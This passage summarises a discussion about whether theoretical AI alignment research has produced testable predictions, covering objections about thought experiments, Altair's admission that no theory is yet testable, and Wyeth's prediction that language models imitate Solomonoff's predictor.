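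Another participant objected that thought experiments and pure reasoning had produced some of the most important ideas in science, including relativity and information theory. The critic answered that scientists had later tested and corrected those ideas. Someone else pointed out that Turing wrote his 1936 paper to settle a question in pure mathematics, not to help anyone build a computer. This supports Altair's case by showing that a theory can become useful without its author planning it, but it also makes such success look more like luck.

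Nate Showell compared the field to string theory and asked for a testable prediction about current or near-future systems. Altair said that the goal was to produce such predictions, but that after more than three years of work no theory was ready to test, and that it might take a few more years.

Wyeth did predict that language models would be reasonably good at imitating Solomonoff's predictor without any special training. He thought that early results and Bloem's experiment on random data supported this, though he admitted that the connection was "very loose". The tests that Zenil and colleagues published in 2026 were less encouraging, since only the best models behaved at all as Wyeth had expected. His prediction also concerned how models learn from data. Nobody in the exchange predicted what goals an AI would have, or whether it would let people correct those goals.
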